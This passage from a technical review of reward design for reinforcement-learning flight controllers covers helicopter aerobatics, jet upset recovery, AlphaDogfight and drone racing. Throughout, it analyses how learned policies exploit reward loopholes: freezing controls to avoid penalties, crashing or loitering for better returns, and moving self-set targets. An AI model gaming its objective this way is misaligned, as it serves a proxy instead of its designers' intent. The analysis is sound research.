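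Abbeel and colleagues flew two complete airshows, each a rapid sequence of loops, rolls, flips, tic-tocs and other manoeuvres with no pause to recover. Twenty times a second during flight, the computer recalculated its plan for the next 2 seconds, starting from the helicopter's actual state. This helped most in wind. Gusts of about 20 miles per hour once pushed the helicopter so far off course during a tic-toc that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back.

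The first flight of one airshow had an average position error of 3.29 metres, more than twice the helicopter's length, even though the controller had been nearly perfect in the simulator. The simulated result was weak evidence of real performance because the local models came from the same demonstrations as the target trajectory, which made the target easy to fly in simulation. Adding data from the helicopter's own flights to the model reduced the error to 1.75 metres.

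The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations, and the flight plots show that it followed the target more consistently than he did. This is good evidence that the computer flew more precisely, but weaker evidence that its aerobatics were better, because the target was an estimate of what the pilot had been trying to fly and no independent judge compared his flying with the computer's.

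The group also used the pilot's recordings to land the helicopter without engine power. In this emergency procedure, called autorotation, air flowing up through the blades keeps the rotor spinning as the helicopter descends. The pilot then uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down just above the ground. For the glide, the group set target speeds typical of the pilot's flights. For the final slowdown, it used his best demonstration, altered to end with no forward speed. All 25 autonomous landings were gentle and caused no damage.

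The hardest manoeuvre, known as chaos, combines repeated flips with a fast spin around the rotor's axis. The spin made the usual linear approximations too inaccurate, so the group removed it from both the physics model and the cost function, controlled only the rotor's tilt and movement, and commanded a separate spin of 320 degrees per second. The pilot needed to demonstrate only flips, so the helicopter could go somewhat beyond what it had been shown.

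### What the demonstrations replaced

Even so, almost every part of the method relied on an expert who could fly the helicopter near its limits. Policies trained in simulation, such as those of Saj and colleagues, do not need a pilot's demonstrations, so a designer can train them to perform manoeuvres that no human can. Domain randomisation can also reduce the need to fit a simulator closely to one machine.

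In return, the Stanford helicopter never had to learn by crashing, and its reward left little room for specification gaming. The reward penalises deviation from a target trajectory, so unlike the bicycle's shaping reward, it offers no bonus to collect, and a helicopter that circles in the wrong place is penalised at every step. Tracking the whole state, including orientation, also rules out shortcuts like the upside-down brick. However, it also stops the controller from finding a better way to fly a manoeuvre, because any departure from the target is penalised, even an improvement.

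## Jet aerobatics and upset recovery: adding penalties one at a time

Engineers at Turkish Aerospace took the Stanford group's idea of tracking a recorded flight and applied it to a jet, using reinforcement learning instead of the helicopter's control calculations. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (Cilan, Demir et al., 2026) describes policies trained to fly aerobatics in an F-16 and in the Hürjet, the company's advanced jet trainer. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan et al., 2026) describes a policy trained to return the Hürjet to level flight from a dangerous attitude. The same five engineers wrote both papers, and all the flights were simulated. The papers appeared in April 2026 but link to videos from 2024, so the work is probably about two years older.

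### Aerobatics from a single recording

Cilan and colleagues report on a loop, a barrel roll and an Immelmann turn, which is half a loop followed by half a roll. Test pilots flew the manoeuvres in a simulator, and the team used one recording of each as the target. The target gives the aircraft's roll angle, heading, speed and flight-path angle (how steeply it climbs or descends) at every step. Unlike the helicopter's target, it leaves out position, so an aircraft that flies a perfect loop 100 metres to one side loses no reward. A target based on position would have suited only one type of aircraft and one set of starting conditions.

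The team divides each error by a scale and converts the result, e, into a score:

score = 1 − e/(1 + e)

A perfect match scores 1, an error equal to the scale scores 0.5, and a very large error scores close to 0. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, minus penalties for abruptly changing the stick, rudder and throttle commands. The weights depend on the manoeuvre, with more weight on the flight path for a loop and on the roll angle for a barrel roll.

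Cilan and colleagues also wrote some targets by hand. In their target for a loop, the aircraft starts in level flight and its flight-path angle rises steadily to 90 degrees while the wings stay level. They had to tune such rates to suit the aircraft. The Hürjet, for example, cannot pitch fast enough to complete a loop in 15 seconds. The hand-written targets lacked the small irregularities of a pilot's flying, so the policies trained on them flew more smoothly but looked less human.

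The team says its policies fly as well as a professional pilot, citing simulation data and the opinion of test pilots who worked for the company. It doesn't report scores, the number of judges or the test procedure. The published plots show the policies following their targets, but this is weak evidence of pilot-level flying because in half of the plots the target is itself a pilot's flight. The team had similar success with 27 other pilot trajectories, which is better evidence that the method works for more than three manoeuvres.

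### Four rewards for recovering from an upset

An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight. By a common definition, an aircraft is in an upset when its nose is more than 25 degrees above the horizon or more than 10 degrees below it, or when it banks more than 45 degrees. Upsets include stalls, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and spins, in which the two wings produce unequal lift and the aircraft descends in a corkscrew. Demir and colleagues wanted a system that a pilot could switch on to recover from any upset. Their policy controls only the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the elevator, which pitches it.

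**Attitude errors.** The first reward contained only the two goals, level wings and a level flight path:

reward = 1 − w₁ × B/(1 + B) − w₂ × P/(1 + P)

B is the bank angle and P is the flight-path angle, each divided by its own scale. The two weights were equal at first, but the final values were 0.25 for bank and 0.75 for flight path. The paper gives the scales as 0.157 and 4.5 without units. If the first is in radians and the second in degrees, a bank of 9 degrees or a flight-path angle of 4.5 degrees halves the score for its term.

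On this reading, and with the final weights, an aircraft climbing at 45 degrees and banked at 100 degrees receives a reward of about 0.09 per step, and one in level flight receives 1. Reducing the climb from 45 degrees to 35 adds less than 0.02 per step, while reducing it from 10 degrees to 0 adds about 0.52. The reward therefore gives the learner much weaker guidance in a severe upset than near level flight. When policies were trained on this reward, their commands began to oscillate after a while, which was not penalized because the reward had no term for commands.

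**Command changes.** To stop the oscillation, the team added two penalties:

reward = attitude reward − 0.1 × A − 0.1 × E

A and E are the changes in the aileron and elevator commands since the previous step, each as a fraction of the largest possible change. These terms are linear, so doubling the change doubles the penalty. With the e/(1 + e) formula, the penalty for a violent reversal of the stick could have been only slightly larger than for a moderate one.

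The commands became smoother, but when the team raised the penalty weights too far, the policy stopped moving the stick. A policy that does nothing avoids every command penalty and still earns the small attitude reward. A later section describes the same trade-off on real quadrotors.

**Conditional rewards.** The third version did not respond to a fault in the aircraft's behaviour. The team wanted to specify an order, such as levelling the flight path first and the wings second. It did this by multiplying one score by the other:

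reward = w₂ × S + w₁ × S × T − command penalties

S is the flight-path score, 1 − P/(1 + P), and T is the corresponding score for bank. The team also tried the opposite order, but neither order produced an acceptable policy, even after a search for better training settings, because the policies could not correct the flight path without also levelling the wings.

The multiplication probably made learning harder. In a 45-degree climb S is about 0.09, so levelling the wings earns only about 9 percent as much reward as before. The learner then gets little guidance about its bank angle until it has nearly corrected the flight path, even though the bank angle determines which way lift points and so how the flight path can change.

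**Load factor.** The load factor is the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight, measured in g. It is 1 g in level flight and becomes negative when a pilot pushes the nose down hard enough to be lifted out of the seat. From nose-high upsets, the earlier policies corrected bank and flight path at the same time and often exposed the pilot to negative g. Demir and colleagues considered anything below −2 g potentially lethal, so they added a termination condition:

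end the episode if load factor < −2 g

The new policy handled nose-high upsets differently. It kept the aircraft upside down or nearly so, brought the flight path down to level, and then rolled upright. When the aircraft is upside down, pulling the nose towards the ground presses the pilot into the seat, so the load stays positive. Recovery from nose-low upsets hardly changed because it had not required negative g.

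It is unclear how much of this came from the load limit. The paper says the fourth version also made the bank score depend on the flight path, which would itself encourage the policy to leave the roll until last. But its results section says conditional rewards did not help, and recommends using the attitude errors, command penalties and load limit without them.

The team compared the learned policy with a classical controller from two nose-high starting positions:

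| Starting attitude | Time to level the wings, learned | Time to level the wings, classical | Time to level the flight path, learned | Time to level the flight path, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banked 100°, climbing at 45° | about 6 s | about 8 s | about 8 s | not fully levelled |
| Banked 30°, climbing at 60° | about 8 s | about 12 s | about 10 s | not fully levelled |

In the first case, only the classical controller exposed the pilot to negative g. Experts from the company compared the two controllers across the full range of upsets and preferred the learned policy's timing, but the paper gives times for only these two cases. The published reward has no term for lost height, airspeed or high positive g. A recovery that lost a lot of height would therefore score as well as one that lost little, although the difference could matter a great deal near the ground.

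### When it is better to crash, and when to linger

Ending an episode early penalizes a policy only if the rest of the flight would have earned positive reward. Demir and colleagues subtract the attitude errors from 1, which keeps the reward positive unless the commands change very sharply. A policy that breaks the load limit ends the episode and loses that future reward.

If the reward had left out the 1 and only penalised the errors, the best policy would stay the same in episodes of fixed length, because every flight's total reward would fall by the same amount. But the load limit can end an episode early. An aircraft in the 45-degree climb would earn −0.91 a step instead of 0.09, and the agent could avoid further penalties by pushing the nose down past −2 g, the most dangerous response, even though the limit was meant to protect the pilot.

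A constant penalty makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose a policy loses 1 point a step, has 300 steps left and has not yet learned to reach its goal. If crashing has a penalty of 100, it beats flying on by 200 points. The hovering drone that could not get close to its target had the same incentive. With a discount factor γ, the cost of flying on for n steps is

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

and crashing pays whenever its penalty is smaller than this. The discount factor can therefore reverse the result:

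| Discount factor | Return from flying on | Return from crashing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | −300 | −100 | crash |
| 0.999 | −259 | −100 | crash |
| 0.99 | −95 | −100 | fly on, narrowly |
| 0.9 | −10 | −100 | fly on |

A designer who raises the discount factor so that the policy plans further ahead may therefore have to raise the crash penalty too. The incentive to crash mainly affects learners that have not yet found anything better. A policy that can reach the goal in 50 steps loses only 50 points and gains nothing by crashing. Neither jet-trainer paper reports a policy that crashed on purpose.

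A positive per-step reward can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the policy earns 1 point a step, and reaching the goal earns 100 points and ends the episode. With 300 steps left and no discount, finishing immediately earns 100 points, while waiting until the last step to finish earns 400.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) deals with this problem in a drone trained to intercept other aircraft. The drone earns reward for closing in and for keeping its target in the camera's view. It loses reward when the distance grows, but the formula levels off at high speed, so the gains and losses do not cancel as they would with potential-based shaping. Approaching for 30 steps at the designers' "safe" closing speed earns about 23 points before weighting. Retreating the same distance at three times that speed takes 10 steps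 and loses about 10 points. In principle, the drone could repeat this cycle indefinitely for a net gain, like the bicycle circling its starting point.

The team made the interception bonus proportional to the time remaining to remove the incentive to loiter. This works only if the bonus falls faster than the other rewards accumulate. For example, if the bonus is 2 points for every step left and the drone can earn at most 1 point a step by waiting, each step of delay loses it at least 1 point overall.

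Timeouts alone do not show that a reward encourages lingering. In *ACE*, a thesis on simulated air combat, Greco (2025) trained an F-16 to reach a point in the sky. Early in training, crashes fell almost to zero and timeouts rose sharply, because the aircraft stayed under control but did not reach the point in time. The best policies succeeded in 44 percent of 100 test flights. Under the reward printed in the thesis, an aircraft gains nothing by waiting, because it is penalised for errors at every step and receives 500 points for arriving. However, that formula can never yield more than 500 points, and the average test scores ranged from 942 to 1,486, so the training code probably used a different reward. Without knowing that reward, one cannot tell whether the timeouts came from the incentive or from poor flying.

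### Penalising the angle of attack

Termination conditions do not always teach a policy to avoid what triggers them. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' drone could stall if its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) grew too large, so they first ended every episode in which this angle passed 25 degrees. Many episodes ended in stalls, and the policy did not learn to avoid them.

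They could not penalise every angle of attack, because a wing needs some to produce lift. They instead added a penalty that starts at a warning angle and reaches its maximum at a limit:

penalty = (1 − e^(−3a))/(1 − e^(−3))

Here a rises from 0 at the warning angle to 1 at the limit. Halfway between them, the penalty is 82 percent of its maximum, so the policy receives a strong signal well before the limit. In a sample simulated flight, the angle of attack stayed within 10 degrees, where the penalty begins.

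Ending the episode gives the same signal whether the aircraft exceeds a limit by a little or a lot, and no signal as it approaches the limit. This may have been enough for the jet trainer, which could avoid negative g by taking a different route to level flight. Avoiding a stall requires continuous small adjustments, so a graded penalty probably helps more. Cilan and colleagues also tried ending episodes when the jet strayed too far from its target, such as by more than 30 degrees in flight-path angle during a loop. This made no difference to training, so they dropped the rule. A later section describes a walking robot for which removing a termination condition had a much larger effect, and another covers hard constraints as an alternative to penalties.

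The drone's controls still oscillated under the stricter angle-of-attack penalty. Policies trained with a weaker version moved the elevator continuously up to its limits. With the stricter one, the policy instead moved the rudder rapidly from side to side, both in the simulator and on the real drone. The rudder mainly swings the nose sideways, which has little effect on the angle of attack. The reward also penalised abrupt changes in every control, but evidently not enough to prevent this.

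### From head-on attacks in a simulator to rules in the air

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 produced an earlier example of a policy flying in ways that would be unacceptable in a real aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build programs to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none.

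The program did rely on head-on attacks, as the press reported. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by the organisers, attributes its success over the other programs to aggressive and accurate "forward gun attacks". The organisers say it beat Banger with quick kills at the merge, when two approaching fighters pass each other. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), whose team competed, also says that Heron's program won by facing its opponents and shooting, which fighter pilots do not typically do.

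The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* adds that the program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision before turning away. It says pilots in training may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at such close range may also fly into the debris. The rules probably forbid close head-on gun passes rather than all face-offs, because later test flights included nose-to-nose engagements and reportedly followed all training rules.

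It is debatable whether this was specification gaming. The contest asked for a program that could win simulated dogfights, and Heron's did. The Washington Times (2024) notes that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, so it did not learn a way around them. The simulator also gave it a major advantage by providing exact information about both aircraft. A co-host of the event, who graduated from the Air Force weapons school, told Aviation Today (2020) that the program's aim was "superhuman" but that pilots never have such information in real combat. A head-on gun attack that depends on perfect information might fail in a real aircraft even if the rules allowed it.

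DeMay and colleagues do not describe Heron's reward. Their own laboratory built practice opponents for the contest and avoided reward shaping where it could, because shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. The laboratory trained its programs against earlier versions of themselves and made the task harder whenever they won often enough. This may avoid loopholes in a shaped reward, but rewarding a program only for winning still does not penalise it for breaking a safety rule that does not affect the result.

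DARPA continued the work on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a computer program can fly. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) quotes programme manager Ryan Hefron as saying the earlier simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added one before the live dogfights, but the article does not specify whether they used a penalty, a termination condition or a limit outside the policy. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that they also encoded safety algorithms for the program, sometimes revising the flight-control software within a day.

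Kohler (2024) says in an Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The program first flew defensive manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot, then attacked and flew nose to nose. The aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, 20 times the distance reported from the simulator. Safety pilots on board could switch the program off, but never had to during the dogfights.

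The first of these dogfights took place in September 2023. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the program followed all training rules. Hefron declined to say who won because the results are classified, so the public does not know whether the program can still beat a human pilot when it must follow the same rules.

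## Quadrotors flying through gates: progress rewards and automatic curricula

In drone racing, a quadrotor must fly through a series of gates in the right order as fast as it can. Lap time measures success exactly, but an untrained policy never finishes a lap, so designers reward the drone for getting closer to the next gate. Some aerobatic tasks also require a particular tilt at the gate, such as upside down. Rewarding progress toward the gate is less effective for these tasks, and a curriculum has worked better than adding more rewards.

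### Getting closer to the next gate

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained two kinds of racing policy. The state-based policy receives the drone's exact motion and the positions of the next two gates. The camera-based policy receives a small image, together with the drone's orientation, velocity and rotation. Both earn the sum of these terms, with different weights:

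| Term | What it measures | Weight, state-based | Weight, camera-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | metres gained towards the centre of the next gate | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gate | bonus for passing a gate, smaller if off centre | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Crash | fixed penalty | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Body rate | square of the roll and pitch rates, relative to the maximum | −0.001 | −0.01 |
| Thrust command | sudden departure from recent commands | −0.0001 | −0.05 |
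| Roll and pitch commands | the same | −0.0002 | −0.01 |
| Yaw command | the same | −0.0002 | −0.01 |

If dₜ is the distance to the next gate at step t, the state-based progress reward is λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), where λ is the weight. With λ at 1, the rewards for a stretch of flight towards one gate add up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ

The total progress reward depends only on the drone's first and last distances from the gate, because the distances in between cancel. A drone that flies from 10 metres away to 4 metres and back gains 6 points and then loses 6, so flying back and forth earns nothing.

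This is almost the potential-based formula from the bicycle section, with the potential set to −d. The exact formula includes the discount factor and gives dₜ₋₁ − γdₜ, which is larger by (1 − γ)dₜ. The racing reward therefore equals potential-based shaping plus a small penalty at every step for being far from the gate, which encourages the drone to hurry. With γ at 0.99 and the gate 10 metres away, the penalty is 0.1 a step. Because the racing reward leaves out the discount factor, going back and forth earns slightly more than staying put, as it did for the bicycle, but flying through the gate earns much more than either.

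When the drone passes a gate, the next one becomes its target and the distance jumps back up. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of this reward that measures both distances to the same gate, so the drone is not penalized when its target changes. The total reward for a complete lap is then roughly the length of the course. Unlike the bicycle's circles, this loop is the intended task, and the drone cannot earn reward for the same gate again until it has flown through the others. The reward has no term for lap time, but in an episode of fixed length a faster drone completes more laps and earns more.

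Progress makes up most of the reward. Suppose a gate is 10 metres away and 1.5 metres wide, and the state-based drone passes 30 centimetres from its centre. It earns 10 points for progress and 0.6 for the gate. The crash penalty is only 4 points, so a drone early in training that flies 10 metres forward and then crashes scores about 6, while one that hovers scores 0. This encourages the drone to move forward, whereas the drone in the earlier hovering example could gain by crashing at once.

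### Keeping the gate in view

A policy that steers by camera can get lost if it stops looking at the gates. Green and colleagues therefore multiply its progress by a factor v, but only when the drone is getting closer:

progress reward = 0.8 × v × (metres gained) or −0.8 × (metres lost)

The factor is 1 when the camera points straight through the gate, at right angles to its plane, and falls to 0 as the camera turns side-on.

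Multiplying both gains and losses by v would have created a loophole. The drone could fly 6 metres forward with its camera facing the gate, turn the camera away, and fly back without losing points, earning 4.8 points per round trip. The actual rule multiplies only gains by v, so the return trip always loses 4.8 points and a round trip earns nothing at best. If the camera is half aligned on the approach, the round trip loses 2.4 points.

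The rule's drawback is that the total reward now depends on the route. In a split-S, the drone passes through an upper gate, then dives back in the opposite direction through another directly below it. If it overshoots by 3 metres, it loses 2.4 points, and if v averages 0.5 on the way back, it regains only 1.2. The state-based drone would regain the full 2.4. The camera-based policy therefore has an incentive to take a slower route that keeps the gate in view, although the gate bonus of 4 more than offsets a loss of this size.

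The camera-based policy also faces much heavier penalties for abrupt commands. At 10 metres per second and 100 commands a second, it gains at most 0.08 reward per step for progress and loses about 0.05 for a full-scale jump in thrust. The state-based policy loses about 0.0001 for the same jump. The published formula for the camera-based gate bonus has two minus signs that, taken literally, would reward the drone for missing the centre of the gate. In the accompanying description this term is a penalty, so the sign error is probably only in print.

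### Swift against the champions

Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots using only its own sensors. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained it with a reward for progress and smooth commands, a penalty of 5 for a crash, and a bonus at every step for pointing the camera at the next gate. A drone can collect such a bonus while hovering, so the bonus must have a small weight relative to progress. Green and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying progress by v, so a drone that stays where it is earns nothing.

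Training took 50 minutes in a simulator. The team then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the drone's motion and its estimates of position differed from the simulation, and continued training with these differences included. On a 75-metre course with seven gates, Swift raced three champions over three laps. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any of theirs.

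Swift's drone and the pilots' drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots took 220 on average. Swift also had an inertial sensor, whereas the pilots could not feel their drones accelerate. The pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's.

Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. Fast laps were a good proxy for winning, but the reward had no term for the opponent, which the policy could not observe. Swift therefore flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while the pilots could slow down to protect a lead. Swift was also not trained to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail.

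### A better objective or a better optimiser

Song and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning was beating optimal control, the family of methods that includes the Stanford helicopter's controllers. They compared a learned policy with two optimal control methods. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then follows it moment by moment. Contouring control follows a path but adjusts the timing as it flies. The table gives average lap times and success rates on the same course.

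| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple simulator used for design | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| A more realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| The real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest in the simple simulator but the most reliable everywhere. To find out why, Song and colleagues first had both methods follow the precomputed flight. Reinforcement learning followed it less accurately than optimal control did, and both performed worse in the realistic simulator. They then used the same learning algorithm, without domain randomisation, to train one policy to follow the precomputed flight and another to make progress through the gates. In the realistic simulator, the path-following policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate. They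 concluded that reinforcement learning outperforms optimal control because it can optimise a better objective, not because it is a better optimiser.

The second experiment is good evidence that the objective matters, but the precomputed flight left especially little room for error. It used all the available thrust, so a drone that fell behind had none to spare for catching up. An earlier team had reserved some thrust when planning the flight, and its real drone then succeeded every time, with a slower lap of 6.12 seconds. A progress reward sets no schedule, so a drone that falls behind can continue from where it is.

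A good objective was not always enough either. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested an earlier racing policy trained in an idealised simulator, it could not finish a lap once they made the simulated physics or sensing more realistic. Even a version trained with domain randomisation failed. These failures are hard to reconcile with the perfect score in the table, though details of the training or the drones may explain the difference. Optimal control has also improved. In a simulated comparison by Green and colleagues, a newer form of contouring control completed a split-S course in 5.38 seconds and their learned policy took 5.42, although the controller needed tuning for that course.

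Song and colleagues also raced a policy against the same three champions in June 2022, and it recorded the best lap times. They trained it in ten minutes, and their drone reached 108 kilometres per hour. However, motion-capture cameras around the arena gave the policy a nearly perfect measurement of the drone's position, which the pilots did not have.

### The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi

Swift raced without motion capture but had needed it to collect the data for its final training. The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned motion capture altogether. They supplied every team with the same drone, which had one forward-facing camera, and set a course of 11 gates in an indoor hall. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology.

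Their policy is a small network that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. One version won the time trial for autonomous drones, in which each team had 15 minutes to record its fastest two laps. The Delft drone reached about 100 kilometres per hour during the competition. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes an entry that planned its path instead and reached 43 kilometres per hour in the time trial. The two entries differed in much more than their control method, so the difference in speed does not show how much reinforcement learning helped.

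The Delft drone then beat three human pilots in a knockout tournament. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* describes the pilots as former world champions of the Drone Champions League. The drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent recorded a finishing time. Pilots who finished their semi-final or runner-up heats took between 19.14 and 20.74 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster. The published results give no time for either side in the final, so that race provides little evidence about speed.

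During the competition, the team trained several policies with different reward weights and amounts of randomisation. The faster policies were less reliable. The most reliable policy completed 88 percent of 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial completed 5 of 7. Both its crashes happened because hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its limit, which corrupted the drone's position estimate. The team then made the drone replace out-of-range readings with predictions from a physics model, and the remaining three flights succeeded.

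The simulator predicted lap times well, but it predicted crash rates poorly because it did not reproduce errors in the drone's vision. In another event, four autonomous drones flew the course together. The Delft drone caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and came third. It could not detect other aircraft, and Swift had lost four races for the same reason.

The Delft policy also needed an explicit penalty for looking away from the gates. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this to separating vision from control, which means the policy trains on position estimates and never learns that looking away makes them worse. They suggest that a policy trained directly on images would need less reward shaping. Green and colleagues trained on images and still found it worthwhile to reward a good view, so training on images may reduce the need for shaping but not remove it.

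### Courses the policy has not seen

Swift and the Delft policies trained for the course they would race on. Green and colleagues tested what happens when the course changes. They trained one policy on a figure-of-eight, then added a gate on the path it already flew, so the drone did not need to change its route. It passed through the extra gate and crashed. Another policy, tested on a course it had not trained on, turned the wrong way at the first gate, apparently because its training course had required that turn.

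These policies seem to have memorised one flight, which complicates Song and colleagues' explanation. They credited the progress reward with freeing the drone from a reference trajectory. It does, but a drone trained on a single course gains little from that freedom beyond the ability to correct small disturbances.

To train a more general policy, Green and colleagues ran 96 simulated courses in parallel and replaced each one when the policy stopped improving on it. A fixed score would not have worked as a curriculum gate, because a long course offers more reward than a short one. They instead calculated the correlation c between reward and time over the last 600 rounds of training, and replaced the course with probability

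1/(1 + 1000c²)

A correlation of 0.1 gives a 9 percent chance of replacement, and a correlation of 0.01 gives 91 percent. This test does not distinguish courses the policy has mastered from courses on which it is stuck, but further practice on either teaches it little. Before the team added other refinements, replacing courses this way improved a combined score for success and speed by about 10 percent, while replacing them at random worsened it by about 3 percent. Generating courses along smooth curves helped more, roughly doubling the score compared with placing gates at random.

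On 40 unseen courses in simulation, the state-based policy succeeded in 70 percent of flights and the camera-based one in 61 percent. Policies trained with an earlier method that adapted the courses during training succeeded in 2.4 percent, and policies trained on a single course never succeeded. The general policy was about 15 percent slower than the single-course policies were on the courses they had trained on. With motion capture, the state-based policy also flew a real drone through four courses without crashing.

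The camera-based version flew only in simulation, where the images showed the next gate brighter than the others. A real camera would not mark the next gate this way. Even the better policy failed in three flights out of ten, and the team has not tested moving gates or unfamiliar obstacles.

### Passing a gate upside down

A racing drone can choose its tilt at a gate. But in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a quadrotor to pass through a series of waypoints, each with a set position and tilt. Unlike the Stanford helicopter, their quadrotor cannot reverse its thrust, so when it is upside down its rotors push it towards the ground. It can pass a gate upside down only as part of a larger movement, such as a vertical loop.

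The main reward is sparse. The drone receives it only when it crosses the plane of the waypoint in the right direction and close enough to the centre:

reward for crossing = F(position error) + F(tilt error) + constant

The function F rises steadily as the error shrinks, then more steeply near zero. With constants chosen for illustration, reducing an error from 2 to 1 adds 1 point, and reducing it from 1 to 0 adds about 1.7. The drone therefore still earns substantial reward for correcting the last few degrees. Smaller terms penalise fast rotation, abrupt commands and flying with the nose pointing away from the direction of travel.

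An untrained policy that begins at the start of the course will rarely cross even the first waypoint correctly. It issues 100 commands a second, and a loop requires a long series of correct commands. Until it succeeds, it receives only the smaller penalties, which may teach it to rotate as little as possible, like the jet policy that stopped moving the stick.

### Moving the start back from the goal

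Han and colleagues solved this by starting most practice flights close to a waypoint. Popov and colleagues had done something similar for the brick-stacking arm, using states recorded from a successful controller. Han and colleagues had no such controller, so they calculated the starting states:

1. They begin with the drone at the waypoint, at the correct tilt, and give it a random velocity within a set range.
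2. They choose a random rate of change of acceleration and calculate where the drone would have been a hundredth of a second earlier. Repeating this step moves the state further back. At 5 metres per second, 20 steps move it back about a metre.
3. They work out the drone's tilt at each earlier moment from its acceleration, since its thrust must account for everything except gravity.
4. The policy practises from these states, while a second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each state.
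5. They select states that the critic rates as moderately difficult, step back from those, and repeat.

Distance alone would be a poor measure of difficulty, because an upright drone just in front of an inverted gate has a much harder task than one further away that is already halfway round its loop. The critic's prediction accounts for this difference, but it is also a proxy and can be wrong. A later section describes a humanoid whose curriculum checks let bad policies advance. Some practice flights start from older states in the curriculum, so that the policy does not forget them, and others start from the real beginning of the course.

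The team compared this curriculum with two alternatives on three courses with moving waypoints. Both alternatives trained from the real start. The first used only the sparse reward and learned very slowly. The second received extra reward for reducing its position and tilt errors and did better, but the curriculum learned fastest and reached the highest reward on every course. The team scored all three from the real start using the original reward, so the curriculum's easier practice flights could not inflate its results.

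The extra reward probably made the best policy harder to find. To fly a loop, the drone must move away from its waypoint, as the bicycle had to ride away from its goal to reach a bridge, and rotate through the wrong tilt. The extra reward penalises both. Han and colleagues say instead that it compromised optimality by making the policy greedy. But it has the same form as racing progress, with gains and losses that cancel on the way to a waypoint, so it should have changed the best policy very little. They show their results only as training curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

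In another simulated test, with stationary waypoints, the policy finished a course in 12.3 seconds with an average tilt error of 10 degrees. A recent planning method took 16.9 seconds, with an error of 23 degrees. The planner also needed about 1.5 seconds to calculate a route, which is too long to react to a moving gate, while the learned policy responds in 0.3 milliseconds.

The policy had trained with waypoints moving at up to 2 metres per second. In sets of 50 simulated flights, it succeeded every time at 1 metre per second, in 92 percent of flights at 2.8 and in 78 percent at 3.4. On the real drone, it passed through four stationary gates in a row and repeated the manoeuvre. It then flew a series of vertical loops through a gate moving sideways at about 1 metre per second, passing through upside down each time. Han and colleagues say no autonomous drone had done this before. Motion capture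 tracked both the drone and the gate. The team doesn't report the number of attempts or crashes, so we can't tell from these flights how reliable the manoeuvre is.

### Letting the learner move its targets

The curriculum of Han and colleagues changes where the drone starts but not the waypoints. Won, Park and Lee (2018), in *Aerobatics Control of Flying Creatures via Self-Regulated Learning*, instead change the targets, for a simulated dragon that flies by flapping its wings. A user draws a path, and the dragon has to follow a target that moves along it. Many paths are physically impossible to follow exactly, because a corner is too sharp or the target orientation leaves out the bank a turn requires. The Stanford group had avoided this problem by taking its targets from a pilot's flights.

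Won and colleagues let the dragon adjust its own targets. Each time it chooses how to move its wings, about five times a second, it also chooses how far to shift the target's position and orientation, how fast to advance it and how much error to allow. The reward depends on how close the dragon is to the adjusted target:

reward = progress along the path × (2 − error/maximum error)

It drops to zero outside the allowed error.

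A learner that sets its own targets can game the reward by moving each target to where the learner already is. Won and colleagues therefore penalised changes to the targets in proportion to the square of their size, which discourages large changes much more than small ones. They also measured the dragon's performance by its distance from the path the user had drawn, because rewards for different targets are not comparable.

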